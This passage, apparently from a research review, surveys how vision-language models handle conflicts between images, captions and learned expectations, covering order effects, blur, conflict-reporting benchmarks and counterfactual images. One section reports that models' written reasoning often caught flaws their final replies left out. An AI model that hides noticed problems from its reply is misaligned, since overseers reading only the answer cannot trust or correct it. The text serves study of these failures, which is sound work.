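The researchers also converted the numbers at each layer of the models into a provisional answer, and counted how often this answer switched between the image's colour and the text's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times elsewhere. Switching was rarer when the false statement was irrelevant because it was about a different shape. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the answer switched only 0.35 times on average in these cases.

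The experiment gives good evidence that making one source harder moves answers towards the other. But the entropy measures how certain a model is about the answer a source supports, not how likely the source is to be true. "The triangle is blue" is easy to read whether its author is careful or careless. In the probability calculations above, the weight of a text depended on how often such texts are right. A model that follows the easier source will therefore give too much weight to clear but false captions. It may also follow a misread image if its certainty stays high.

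### Order, format and dataset

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, challenge the idea that a model has a stable preference. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on factual questions. For each question, they first established which answer a model gave consistently without evidence. Then they gave it two passages, each supporting a different alternative answer, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They tried both orders and swapped which passage was the picture.

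The table gives some of their results. Each score is the rate at which answers followed the image minus the rate at which they followed the text, as a percentage of the sum of the two rates. A positive score means that answers followed the image more often. The passages in ConflictQA are separately written arguments for different answers, while those in NQ-Swap are real passages with the answer, such as a name, replaced.

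| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −69 | 74 | 33 | 30 |
| InternVL3 8B | −93 | 59 | −47 | 22 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Changing the order of the two sources reversed the preference in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in six on NQ-Swap. Many of the open models favoured whichever source came last, but the LLaVA models favoured text in either order. Lee and colleagues conclude that no single factor they examined reliably predicts the preference. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) likewise describes text and image evidence as noncommutative, meaning its effect depends on the order in which the model receives it.

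The effect of order is a serious problem for a simple version of the uncertainty account. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each source alone, so the relative uncertainty would be the same whichever source came first, and it cannot explain why InternVL3 8B moved from −93 to 59. The order of the factors also makes no difference in Bayes' rule.

*Which Source Wins?* (2026) compares how far models' answers shift away from a source when that source is degraded. In arithmetic conflicts, five of six open models moved further from degraded text than from degraded images. With charts, all six moved further from degraded images. This reversal remained after the researchers corrected for how much each kind of degradation lowered accuracy when the model had only that source. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same difference between the two tasks.

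Which source a model follows can depend on the dataset, even when neither the image nor the text is degraded. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Modality Preference* that Qwen3-VL-8B's answers matched the image in 93% of conflicts on one benchmark and 20% on another. On the first benchmark, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text 93% of the time. A model's overall text preference on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on another.

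### A small loss of clarity and a large change in answers

Pan and colleagues also blurred the images in a third benchmark by increasing amounts. The first row of the table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the image alone, and the other rows show its results when it also received conflicting text.

| | Original | Slight blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the image alone | 85.4% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 65.1% |
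| Answers matching the image under conflict | 47.3% | 40.0% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Answers matching the text under conflict | 42.2% | 49.3% | 74.0% | 84.7% |

With the strongest blur, the model could still read almost two thirds of the images, but its answers almost never followed them when the text disagreed. This looks much more abrupt than the smooth curves in *When Modalities Conflict*, but the two findings are compatible. A model that always gives its most probable answer switches completely once the combined evidence supports the other answer more strongly. Suppose the image supports red over blue by 9 to 1 and the text supports blue over red by 8 to 1. The model will answer "red", but a slight blur that lowers the image's odds to 7 to 1 will change the answer to "blue". With the original images here, the evidence for the two answers was nearly balanced, so a modest blur could change the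 answer in a large share of the cases at once.

Whether the switch is a mistake depends on how accurate the texts usually are. Either way, a well-calibrated model should be about equally confident in the two answers near the balance point, but Pan and colleagues recorded only the answers, not the model's confidence. An overseer would need to know whether confidence fell there, because the answer can change from one colour to another without any sign that the decision was close.

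### Whether the findings can be reconciled

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers the most promising reconciliation. The researchers independently added noise to the text and blur to the image, and measured how strongly each source supported its answer on its own. A Bayesian model with two fitted parameters accurately predicted which source the answers followed when both were present. On this account, "blind faith in text" arises largely because the text gives stronger evidence, and a bias towards either source can add to the effect or offset it.

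In the earlier example, where the image reading was red and the text said blue, the right odds were 9 to 4 for red. A bias that triples the weight of the text's answer would change these to 9 to 12, and the model would answer "blue". Better images would still move its answers towards red, but it would need a clearer image than it should to switch to "red".

This explains the falling curves, the sudden switch under blur and the differences between models. It can also fit the results on order if the bias itself depends on order. But a bias that researchers must measure again for every dataset and prompt arrangement is hardly an inherent preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that balance points shifted considerably between datasets, although every curve fell. They interpret the shifts as preferences about particular types of data, but this interpretation describes the variation without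 predicting it.

Lee and colleagues did not measure how uncertain the models were about each passage, so their results don't refute the broader account either. One of their follow-up experiments weakly suggests that legibility matters. When they prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images the way LLaVA does, using views 336 pixels wide, its score with a single passage fell from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's own score of −35. A page of text is probably harder to read in such views, so the uncertainty account would predict a shift away from the image. However, preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen does raised LLaVA's score only to −31.

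*Which Source Wins?* is harder to explain away because it corrected for the loss of accuracy. But a model's confidence may stay high when its accuracy falls, as when it misreads a chart it used to read correctly. A stronger test would measure the entropy of each source in the same arithmetic and chart problems and present the conflicts in both orders. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with high accuracy on a task don't always weight their sources well, so more capable models won't necessarily resolve conflicts better.

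For now, relative uncertainty is a good guide to which way answers shift when one source gets harder and everything else stays the same, but it doesn't reliably predict which source a model will follow in a new setting. Factors other than uncertainty can also decide the answer. Pan and colleagues found 30 attention heads, components that control how much a model draws on each part of its input, and changed their weights without changing the image or text. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers matching the image rose from 47% to 80%, or fell to 1% when they steered the model toward the text.

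### Reading the image before the text

If text can distort how a model interprets a picture, one remedy is to have the model describe the picture before it receives the text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on 499 strange images, such as a bowl of soup with a fork, and 499 ordinary ones. For each strange image, another model wrote a false sentence describing the scene one would normally expect.

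One experiment varied how firmly a sentence in the prompt stated a false claim about the image. A weak version might be "The scene resembles a woman holding balloons", and a medium version "A woman is holding a bunch of balloons". The strongest version was longer and more detailed, and was usually worded as a description of the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the strange images was 26.3% without any text, 39.1% with the weak version, 48.3% with the medium version and 7.9% with the strongest. With the strongest version, 92.0% of its answers adopted the false claim, although the prompt included an instruction to prefer the image in a conflict.

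Lai and Huang's staged procedure calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model acts as a witness, receiving the image and the question but not the text, and reports what it sees with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the second call, it acts as an arbiter and receives the question, the text and the witness's report, but not the image. The arbiter is instructed to prefer the report if it contradicts the text and its confidence is above 0.7. If the confidence is below 0.4 or the witness could not see the relevant detail, the arbiter may rely on the text or general knowledge. With this procedure, GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in only 8.4% of cases, and its accuracy rose to 84.2%.

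Keeping the text from the witness accounts for part of the gain. When the witness could read the text, accuracy was 63.7%, so withholding it added about 20 points. The witness's report alone scored 49.7%, so the arbiter also mattered, perhaps because it turned a general description into a direct answer. Withholding the text brings the model closer to having independent sources, which the simple form of Bayes' rule assumes.

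The 92.0% figure needs care because the questions asked what is typical, such as which utensil people typically use to eat soup. The picture showed a fork, so the scoring counted "fork" as right and "spoon" as wrong. Many people would answer "spoon" even after seeing the fork, and GPT-5.1 was usually wrong on these images even without any text. It scored better with weak and medium false text, which may partly be because those prompts told it to prefer the image and the prompt without text did not. Some of the apparent deference to false text is therefore probably a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

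The result also depends on who wrote the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% when given the image and text together and 85.0% with the staged procedure, but three other models did better without the staged procedure. Even with the original text, Kimi-K2.5 adopted false claims slightly more often under the staged procedure (29.1% against 23.0%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 54.0% to 9.6%.

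The witness's stated confidence seems to have been little help in deciding when to trust the witness. Lai and Huang used Claude Sonnet 4.5's recorded answers to simulate a system that kept the staged answer if the witness's confidence reached a threshold and otherwise used the answer from the image and text together. Accuracy stayed near 79.9% for every threshold from 0 to 0.85 because the confidence scores were bunched together.

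## When the prompt contradicts the image: whether the model signals doubt

When the prompt contradicts the image, a model can give the same answer with lower confidence. It can also mention the contradiction in its reply. Either signal would give an overseer a reason to open the image. Changes in probability are easiest to measure in models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Explicit warnings can be counted only if the model can write them or select an answer option that represents a warning.

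### How far the probabilities move

*MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight decision models, which are VLMs that assign a probability to each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. It also tested five general-purpose VLMs from 2026 (three Qwen models, Gemma 4 12B and LFM2.5-VL-3B), which developers had adapted to make seven of the eight decision models. The general-purpose models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers rescaled their probabilities for the permitted answers to add up to 1.

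The study tested image-text conflict on six kinds of task, including finding defects in manufactured goods, classifying documents and judging whether a robot had finished its job. The researchers added a short description to each question, once true and once false. For a picture of undamaged wood, the false version described "two drilled-looking holes interrupting the wood surface". Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked the descriptions against the images without knowing the right answers. The researchers kept 1,813 pairs in which it judged that the image supported the true version and contradicted the false one.

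On average, false descriptions led the decision models to change 18.8% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and the general models 33.4%. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.8% for Clef-Flash, a decision model, to 51.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. Decision models switched to the false description's answer on 43% of the defect questions they had originally got right, but on only 8% of the document questions. This fits the finding that answers tend to follow the source that is easier to read, since a small flaw in a surface is probably harder to make out than the layout of an invoice.

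Even when the answer stayed the same, its probability moved by an average of 9.0 percentage points in the decision models and 11.0 in the general models. The table compares this with the effect of other added text. The "wrong conclusion" was a sentence that gave a wrong answer and attributed it to a user, an earlier system or a tool. The irrelevant text came from other questions in the same dataset. A positive change in the Brier score means the probabilities got worse.

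| Added text | Average shift, decision models | Change in Brier score | Average shift, general models | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False description | 9.0 points | +0.068 | 11.0 points | +0.144 |
| True description | 6.6 points | −0.031 | 6.1 points | −0.046 |
| Wrong conclusion | 8.9 points | +0.093 | 15.8 points | +0.250 |
| One irrelevant item | 4.9 points | +0.023 | 7.2 points | +0.027 |

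These averages count movement in either direction. After a false description, the probability of the wrong answer it supported rose by 6.1 points in decision models and 9.1 points in general models, so much of the movement was towards the text.

### Doubt or deference

A fall in confidence after a false description could be useful doubt, or it could mean that the model has partly accepted the claim. Four of the six tasks had only two possible answers, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. If the probability of "no defect" falls from 90% to 75%, the probability of "defect" has to rise from 10% to 25%. A Bayesian reasoner who gave the text some weight would produce the same numbers. The shift should therefore be judged by whether its size matches the reliability of the text.

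The worse Brier scores don't settle this. They cover only answers that stayed the same, so accuracy could not change, and any loss of confidence in a correct answer makes the score worse. Every conflicting description was false, so even a reasoner with sensible trust in ordinary captions would have scored worse. True descriptions improved the scores less than false ones harmed them, partly because the Brier score squares errors. If a model is 90% confident in a correct answer, losing ten percentage points raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.04, while gaining ten lowers it only to 0.

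The results with harmless text are better evidence that the models were not just weighing evidence. In decision models, a single irrelevant item moved the probabilities about half as far as a false description did, and in general models about two thirds as far. (The comparison is rough because the irrelevant items covered more kinds of task.) True descriptions, which should not reduce accuracy, lowered it in five of the eight decision models, by 19.0 points in TypeSafe Jev, a commercial service. Some of the movement after a false description is therefore probably a reaction to any extra text, and an overseer could not read it as a sign that the text and image conflict.

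A wrong conclusion turned 17.2% of the decision models' correct answers wrong when it was presented as a tentative user opinion, and 20.9% when the user sounded very confident. When it was attributed to a tool, the figure rose to 29.1%, and to 56.5% in the general models. Trusting a tool more than a user may be reasonable, since many tools are reliable, but a user's confident tone adds little evidence. The models that resisted wrong conclusions also tended to ignore right ones. Qwen3.5-4B corrected 91.9% of its errors when a tool gave the right answer, but abandoned 76.6% of its correct answers when a tool gave a wrong one. The decision model d1-3B corrected only 28.2% of its errors and abandoned 9.5% of its correct answers. Neither model was good at telling right conclusions from wrong ones, and they differed mainly in how much weight they gave to any conclusion.

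Averages over unchanged answers don't show how confident the models were in the answers that turned wrong, which is what an overseer would most like to know. False descriptions turned 22.3% of Gemma 4 12B's correct answers wrong, but the probabilities of its unchanged answers moved by only 3.1 points on average. Its probabilities may have stayed near the extremes until the answer switched, in which case they would have given little warning.

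### Asking about the claim separately

A model might follow a false description because it has misread the image. To check this, Li and colleagues took 456 of the questions and asked the models whether each false description was true of the images. Decision models rejected 86.5% of the descriptions, yet when the same descriptions accompanied the original questions, they answered 26.4% of the questions wrongly. The general models rejected 83.4% of the descriptions and answered 42.2% of the questions wrongly.

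The researchers then added a warning that the text was unverified and an instruction to rely on the images. The decision models' error rate fell to 20.0% and the general models' to 34.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions where the model had rejected the description when asked about it separately. On those, the decision models' error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.7%. On the others, it fell only from 55.0% to 52.4%, as expected if the model had misread the image.

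Misreading therefore explains only some of the errors. This agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that models' internal states can contain information which their answers don't use. It also suggests that a developer could check a prompt by asking a VLM about each factual claim separately and alerting the overseer when the VLM rejects one. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, though, because every claim in it was false. A model that usually answers "no" would have scored well without using the image, and in practice it would produce many false alarms. Some of the 26.4% may also be mistakes the models would have made without any description.

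### How often models report a conflict

The models in that experiment had no option to report that the sources disagreed. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) made this the right answer. The researchers took everyday photographs with captions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash change one object or attribute in each caption. For example, it might change the white cat in a caption about a cat on a red couch to a black one, and the model would then be asked what colour the cat is. Models could choose the image's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer or "Conflicting information – cannot answer". People checked all 1,289 test examples.

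In a second version of the test, models wrote their own answers. The table shows how often some of the models reported the conflict in each version. The last column shows how often they chose the right answer when given the original, accurate caption. Results for that test are available for only some of the open models.

| Model | Reported the conflict, multiple choice | Reported the conflict, written answer | Right with an accurate caption, multiple choice |
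|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 91.6% | |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 81.2% | |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | | 42.7% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 18.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 39.9% | |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 3.8% | 19.8% | |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 97.0% |

Most of the models did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Size did not reliably help, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reported more conflicts in the multiple-choice test (7.1%) than the 30-billion one. Detection rates alone can mislead, as the last column shows. InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, had a far higher detection rate than the other open models, but it got fewer than half of the questions with accurate captions right, so it may have chosen the "conflicting" option too often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have the same fault to a lesser degree, and ruling it out would require their results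 on accurate captions.

Reporting rates also varied by type of conflict. GPT-5 reported 97% of conflicts about animals and 95% of those about colours, but only 76% of those about numbers. On a separate set of 271 captions that misstated where things were, such as left instead of right, it reported 68%.

Popordanoska and colleagues told models to select the "conflicting" option if the image and the description contradicted each other. Their benchmark therefore measures whether a model can report a conflict when told to look for one, although they describe it as a test of spontaneous detection. The scores are probably higher than an overseer should expect when the prompt doesn't mention a possible conflict.

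### Training models to report conflicts

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task, greatly increased how often models reported conflicts. Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 15,000 quality-checked examples, half with altered captions and half with accurate ones. The share of conflicts it reported in written answers rose from zero to 76.9%. Its accuracy with accurate captions fell only from 92.8% to 91.2%, so it had not simply learned to call everything a conflict. When trained instead on about 30,000 examples without quality checks, it reported only 51.8% of conflicts. A second model, mPLUG-Owl, went from 6.6% to 57.5% with the checked examples.

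Training on conflict examples lowered LLaVA's accuracy on two ordinary image question-answering tests, from 60.8% to 43.9% and from 59.0% to 44.6%. The weaker mPLUG-Owl improved on both. The researchers recommend mixing conflict examples with other training data, which seems sensible, although they did not test whether this would prevent the drop in accuracy.

The usefulness of the trained model's warnings would depend on how common conflicts are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs contain a conflict. At the rates above, the model would report 77 of them. It would also get about 79 of the 900 consistent inputs wrong. In the worst case, all of these errors would be false reports of conflict, and about half of the warnings would be false. An overseer might accept that if checking a warning meant opening the image for a few seconds, but not if it required a second medical scan. If only one input in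 100 contained a conflict, as many as 87 of 95 warnings could be false.

### Conflicts within and across modalities

A model may fail to report a conflict because it is bad at noticing contradictions of any kind. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this explanation with 500 photographs and questions. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that agreed with it and another that contradicted it, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a picture to match the contradictory description. This produced the same disagreement between two texts, between two images, and between a text and an image.

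The models were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, all from 2024. The prompt did not mention a conflict, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply acknowledged one. When the sources were both texts or both images, models recognized about 90% of the conflicts. When one was a text and the other an image, the rate fell as low as 3%. These extremes come from different comparisons, since the largest reported drop is 65%. The models noticed conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor image reading alone can't explain the failure.

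Wu and colleagues also tried telling the model to report any conflict it found and, in a separate prompt, asking it directly whether the sources would lead to the same answer. Both prompts raised detection rates, but the rates remained lower for text paired with an image than for two texts or two images. This suggests that the model has trouble comparing text with images, beyond a tendency not to mention conflicts.

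The comparison may still exaggerate the difference. A model that receives two photographs of different activities can naturally describe one after the other, and the judge had instructions to count replies that implied different answers from different sources. A description next to a photograph looks more like extra information about one scene, so it invites a single answer.

The researchers attribute the weakness to an imbalance in how much weight the models give to text and images. They also found a remedy that needs no examples of conflicts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on prompts that combined an image task with an unrelated text task and asked for a reply to both. This doubled the share of text-image conflicts that the model reported, while training on the same tasks one at a time made little difference. The combined training also raised the model's scores on several hard image benchmarks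 by 1 to 4 points, whereas LLaVA's scores fell after training on conflicts alone.

### Finding an error and mentioning it unprompted

An error can appear in more places in an everyday document than in a photograph with a one-line caption. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, planted errors in web pages, slides and posters, such as a wrong brand name in one place on a product page. OpenAI's o1 proposed the errors, and people selected 534 realistic examples. The researchers then asked six models to identify the inconsistent part of the page.

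In free-form answers, o1 found 51.4% of the errors and GPT-4o 33.1%, while four small open models found between 14% and 18%. When the prompt listed descriptions of the page's elements to choose from, GPT-4o improved to 47.8% but o1 hardly changed. Accuracy fell as pages became more crowded. o1 may have had an advantage because it generated the errors. The set also includes contradictions between two texts and errors within a single element, so the overall scores don't measure image-text conflict alone. They do show that a model told that a crowded page contains an error often fails to find it.

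In ordinary use, nobody tells the model that the prompt contains an error. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on 3,146 flawed questions without any hint of a problem. The flaws included contradictions, missing or damaged images, unclear wording and questions that nobody could answer from the material. A panel of three models judged the replies and counted a flaw as detected only if the reply explicitly pointed it out, so silent corrections received no credit.

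On average, models pointed out 33.2% of the flaws. Qwen3-VL-235B did best with 60.0%, followed by two smaller Qwen3-VL models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out 40.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 37.4% and GPT-5.1 31.7%. The benchmark also scores models from 0 to 100 by multiplying the detection rate by the quality of the explanation and the remedy. The average score for contradictions was 21.0. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 51.3 and GPT-5.1 only 7.2, although GPT-5.1 gave the best explanations and remedies when it did mention a flaw. Only about a third of the contradictions were between an image and a text, and the rest were between two images or within the text.

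These rankings differ sharply from the results on altered captions, where GPT-5 reported most conflicts and the small Qwen3-VL models reported very few. Harder questions, different model versions and different instructions may each account for some of the difference. A model can be good at finding a conflict when asked to look for one and still fail to report it otherwise. The Qwen3-VL models' high rates might also partly reflect a tendency to find fault with any question. Because every question in MMPCBench was flawed, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model objects to a sound one.

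Li and colleagues could also read the reasoning that five of the models wrote before replying. On average, the reasoning identified 47% of the flaws and the final reply only 28%. Of the flaws that the reasoning identified, 46% did not appear in the reply, so an overseer who reads only the reply would miss them. This share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. The researchers think that the models omit these flaws in order to comply with the request, although the counts alone can't show why.

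### What counts as the right answer

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the image and the text conflict. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* treats the image as the truth, so if a user asks the colour of a ball that isn't in the picture, the model should reply that there is no ball. Popordanoska and colleagues object to taking either source as the truth. Their example is a radiology report that refers to the wrong patient, where both documents may be accurate but do not belong together. On this view, the model should report the conflict and let a person decide.

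Suppose a photograph shows a blue bus, the caption calls it red, and the question is what colour the bus is. The table shows how three of the benchmarks would score four possible replies, using the written version of CLASH.

| Reply | *MM-SystemOneBias* | *CLASH* | *MMPCBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | Right | Wrong | Flaw missed |
| "Red" | Wrong | Wrong | Flaw missed |
| "The photo shows a blue bus, although the caption calls it red" | Not available | Wrong | Flaw detected |
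| "Conflicting information, cannot answer" | Not available | Right | Flaw detected |

The third reply is arguably the most helpful, since it answers the question and reveals the disagreement. It fails in CLASH because the scoring program searches for a form of the word "conflict" or "contradict", and the instructions tell models not to answer unless both sources support the answer. That rule suits a hospital system that should stop when a report and a scan don't match, but it is much less suitable for someone who only wants a photograph described. The image is enough to answer a question about what the picture shows, but a question about a real bus needs more evidence, because the photograph may be old or the caption may be right.

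The choice of which answer counts as correct also determines whether a model looks calibrated. Qwen3-VL 30B gave the image's answer on 81.5% of the multiple-choice questions in CLASH and reported a conflict on 3.8%. If it had stated 90% confidence every time, it would be overconfident by 8.5 points if the image's answer counted as correct, and by 86.2 points if "conflicting information" did. A calibration score for conflicting inputs therefore means little unless the researchers specify which answer they counted as correct.

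The benchmarks that count warnings recorded what models replied but not how confident they were. MM-SystemOneBias provides probabilities for the same question under true and false descriptions, but its models could not report a conflict. A fuller test would present each image once with an accurate caption and once with an altered one, and ask what the picture shows, how confident the model is in that answer, and how likely the caption is to describe the same object. In the earlier example of a caption that may belong to another picture, the right replies would be "red", 83% and 34%.

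## When the image contradicts what the model has learned to expect

Counterfactual images, such as a picture of a five-legged dog, can show whether a model's answer comes from the picture or from a learned expectation when the prompt is neutral. Most studies that use these images record only answers. The one study that also recorded stated confidence found an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 18%.

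### How researchers make the images

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues made altered pictures on seven topics. For the animals, they had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species and the image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side, then add a leg. They discarded unclear pictures, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They altered logos in a similar way and wrote code to redraw flags and game boards with small changes, such as an extra stripe or a missing chess piece. They then asked questions that didn't hint at the changes, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

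When a model is asked how many legs an ordinary dog has in a picture, it can correctly answer "four" without counting. If the pictured dog has five legs, "five" matches the picture, "four" matches what the model has learned to expect, and any other number suggests a miscount. Researchers therefore use how often a model gives the usual answer as a marker of its reliance on memory. The marker is imperfect because a model that overlooks the extra leg will also answer "four".

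Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on a set of unaltered images. On the altered images, their average counting accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the expected answer instead 75.70% of the time. When they counted animal legs, accuracy was only 2.12%. The overall average includes optical illusions, where guessing scores about 50%, and patterned grids, where the expectation comes from the surrounding cells and not from training. Without those two topics, the average would be 9.2%.

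The researchers also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy fell from 100% on the originals to 25.11% on the altered images. This drop is weaker evidence because the question names the usual number, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered images. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left out yes/no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes".

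CounterCount has 554 pairs of images, each an ordinary picture and an altered copy, such as a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so counting should be easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four options without reasoning first. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a counting test, so one person would probably do slightly worse. When the models got an altered image wrong, they gave the object's usual count 77% of the time.

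Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images (96.9%) but got 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6%.

### Whether models simply count badly

In CounterCount's multiple-choice questions, 77% of the models' errors matched the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so if the models had just been miscounting, only about a third of their errors should have matched it. When models had to supply a number themselves, about 74% of their errors were still the usual count, so the answer options don't explain the pattern.

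Some of these errors could come from overlooking a part, but only in images where the researchers had added one. A model that overlooks legs should give too low a number for a three-legged cat, but models gave the usual count more often when parts were missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra ones (22–36%). When a part was missing, a few of these answers may have been reasonable guesses that it was hidden, though the people in the study rarely assumed this.

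Removing the background also tests the explanation, because it makes a familiar subject harder to recognize. The table shows what happened when Vo and colleagues did this.

| Altered images | Right | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Background removed | 38.1% | 35.1% | 26.7% |

Removing the background cut the share of usual answers by about 41 points but raised accuracy by only 21. Most of the difference was new wrong answers. The background was prompting the usual answer, but many models still couldn't count correctly without it. Removing it may also have made the parts easier to find. When Alzahrani and colleagues changed less of the picture, blurring everything except the counted parts, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points.

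A smaller experiment by Vo and colleagues with the animal pictures most clearly separates reliance on expectation from inability to count. They showed o4-mini and GPT-4.1 a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could count the legs in many of the pictures once it stopped relying on the usual number. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%. Nearly four fifths of its answers were now other wrong numbers, so its reliance on the usual number had been hiding an inability to count the legs in these pictures.

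Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used labelled examples on a larger scale, with questions about number, colour, shape, direction and position. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both kinds of image. The models therefore had abilities that went unused without the examples. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter version got worse at judging direction on altered images.

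About half of the examples showed altered objects, so in Bayesian terms they may also have raised the models' prior odds of an unusual answer. This would explain why Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered counting images but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones.

Sensible expectations explain little of why models give the usual answer when an image has been altered. Five-legged dogs are very rare, and the earlier blue strawberry calculation showed that a reasoner with an unreliable view should sometimes trust its expectation. But a sensible reasoner should change its answers considerably when told that the pictures may be altered. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models this and asked them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on altered images rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Causal experiments such as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* look for the parts of a model where the expectation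 overrides the image.

### Whether cropping and zooming help

If a model misses an unusual detail, enlarging that detail might help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this with PriVE-Bench, a set of ordinary and altered images covering missing parts, counts, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. In an extension called PriVE-Tools, they gave models the altered image along with a view of the relevant region, such as a crop or an enlarged panel. The researchers prepared these views, so the models didn't have to work out where to look.

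The prompts in the main test mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so the results combine the effects of a learned expectation and a reminder of it. The table shows five of the eight models. The last two columns give the changes, in percentage points, using the view (crop or enlarged panel) that gave each model the better accuracy.

| Model | Right, ordinary images | Right, altered images | Usual answer, altered images | Change in accuracy with the better view | Change in usual answers |
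|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −0.7 | +2.8 |

The views helped both commercial models, but five of the six open models did worse even with their better view. Averaged over all eight models, crops lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and enlarged panels by 0.2. The table uses each model's better view, chosen after the fact, so its gains are also slightly larger than a user should expect.

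The effect depended on the task. Crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. In counting, even the best view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, perhaps because a model has to keep track of all the parts instead of finding just one. On brain scans with the tumour region taken from a different type of scan, enlarged panels reduced usual answers by 10.5 points. About half of that drop went to correct answers and half to unclear or noncommittal ones. An overseer might welcome the unclear answers, since they at least give a reason to open the image.

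Sun and colleagues also showed models the ordinary and altered images side by side. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, including GPT-5 (by 7.8 points), but fell by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 12B. However, an overseer will rarely have an ordinary version of the picture to supply.

A model that chooses when to use tools can fail to use them when it needs them. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini access to cropping and zooming through ChatGPT, and it used tools on only 29.7% of questions. Its accuracy was 25.1% with access and 23.2% without. Accuracy averaged 51.6% on the questions where it used tools, but those questions may have been easier. On questions about animals, it was right only 8.3% of the time even when it used tools.

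### Confidence in the usual answer

Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on each altered image. After each answer, they sent a second message asking the model how confident it was. In the table, agreement is the share of the five runs that gave the most common answer.

| | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Agreement across five runs | 90.8% | 94.8% |
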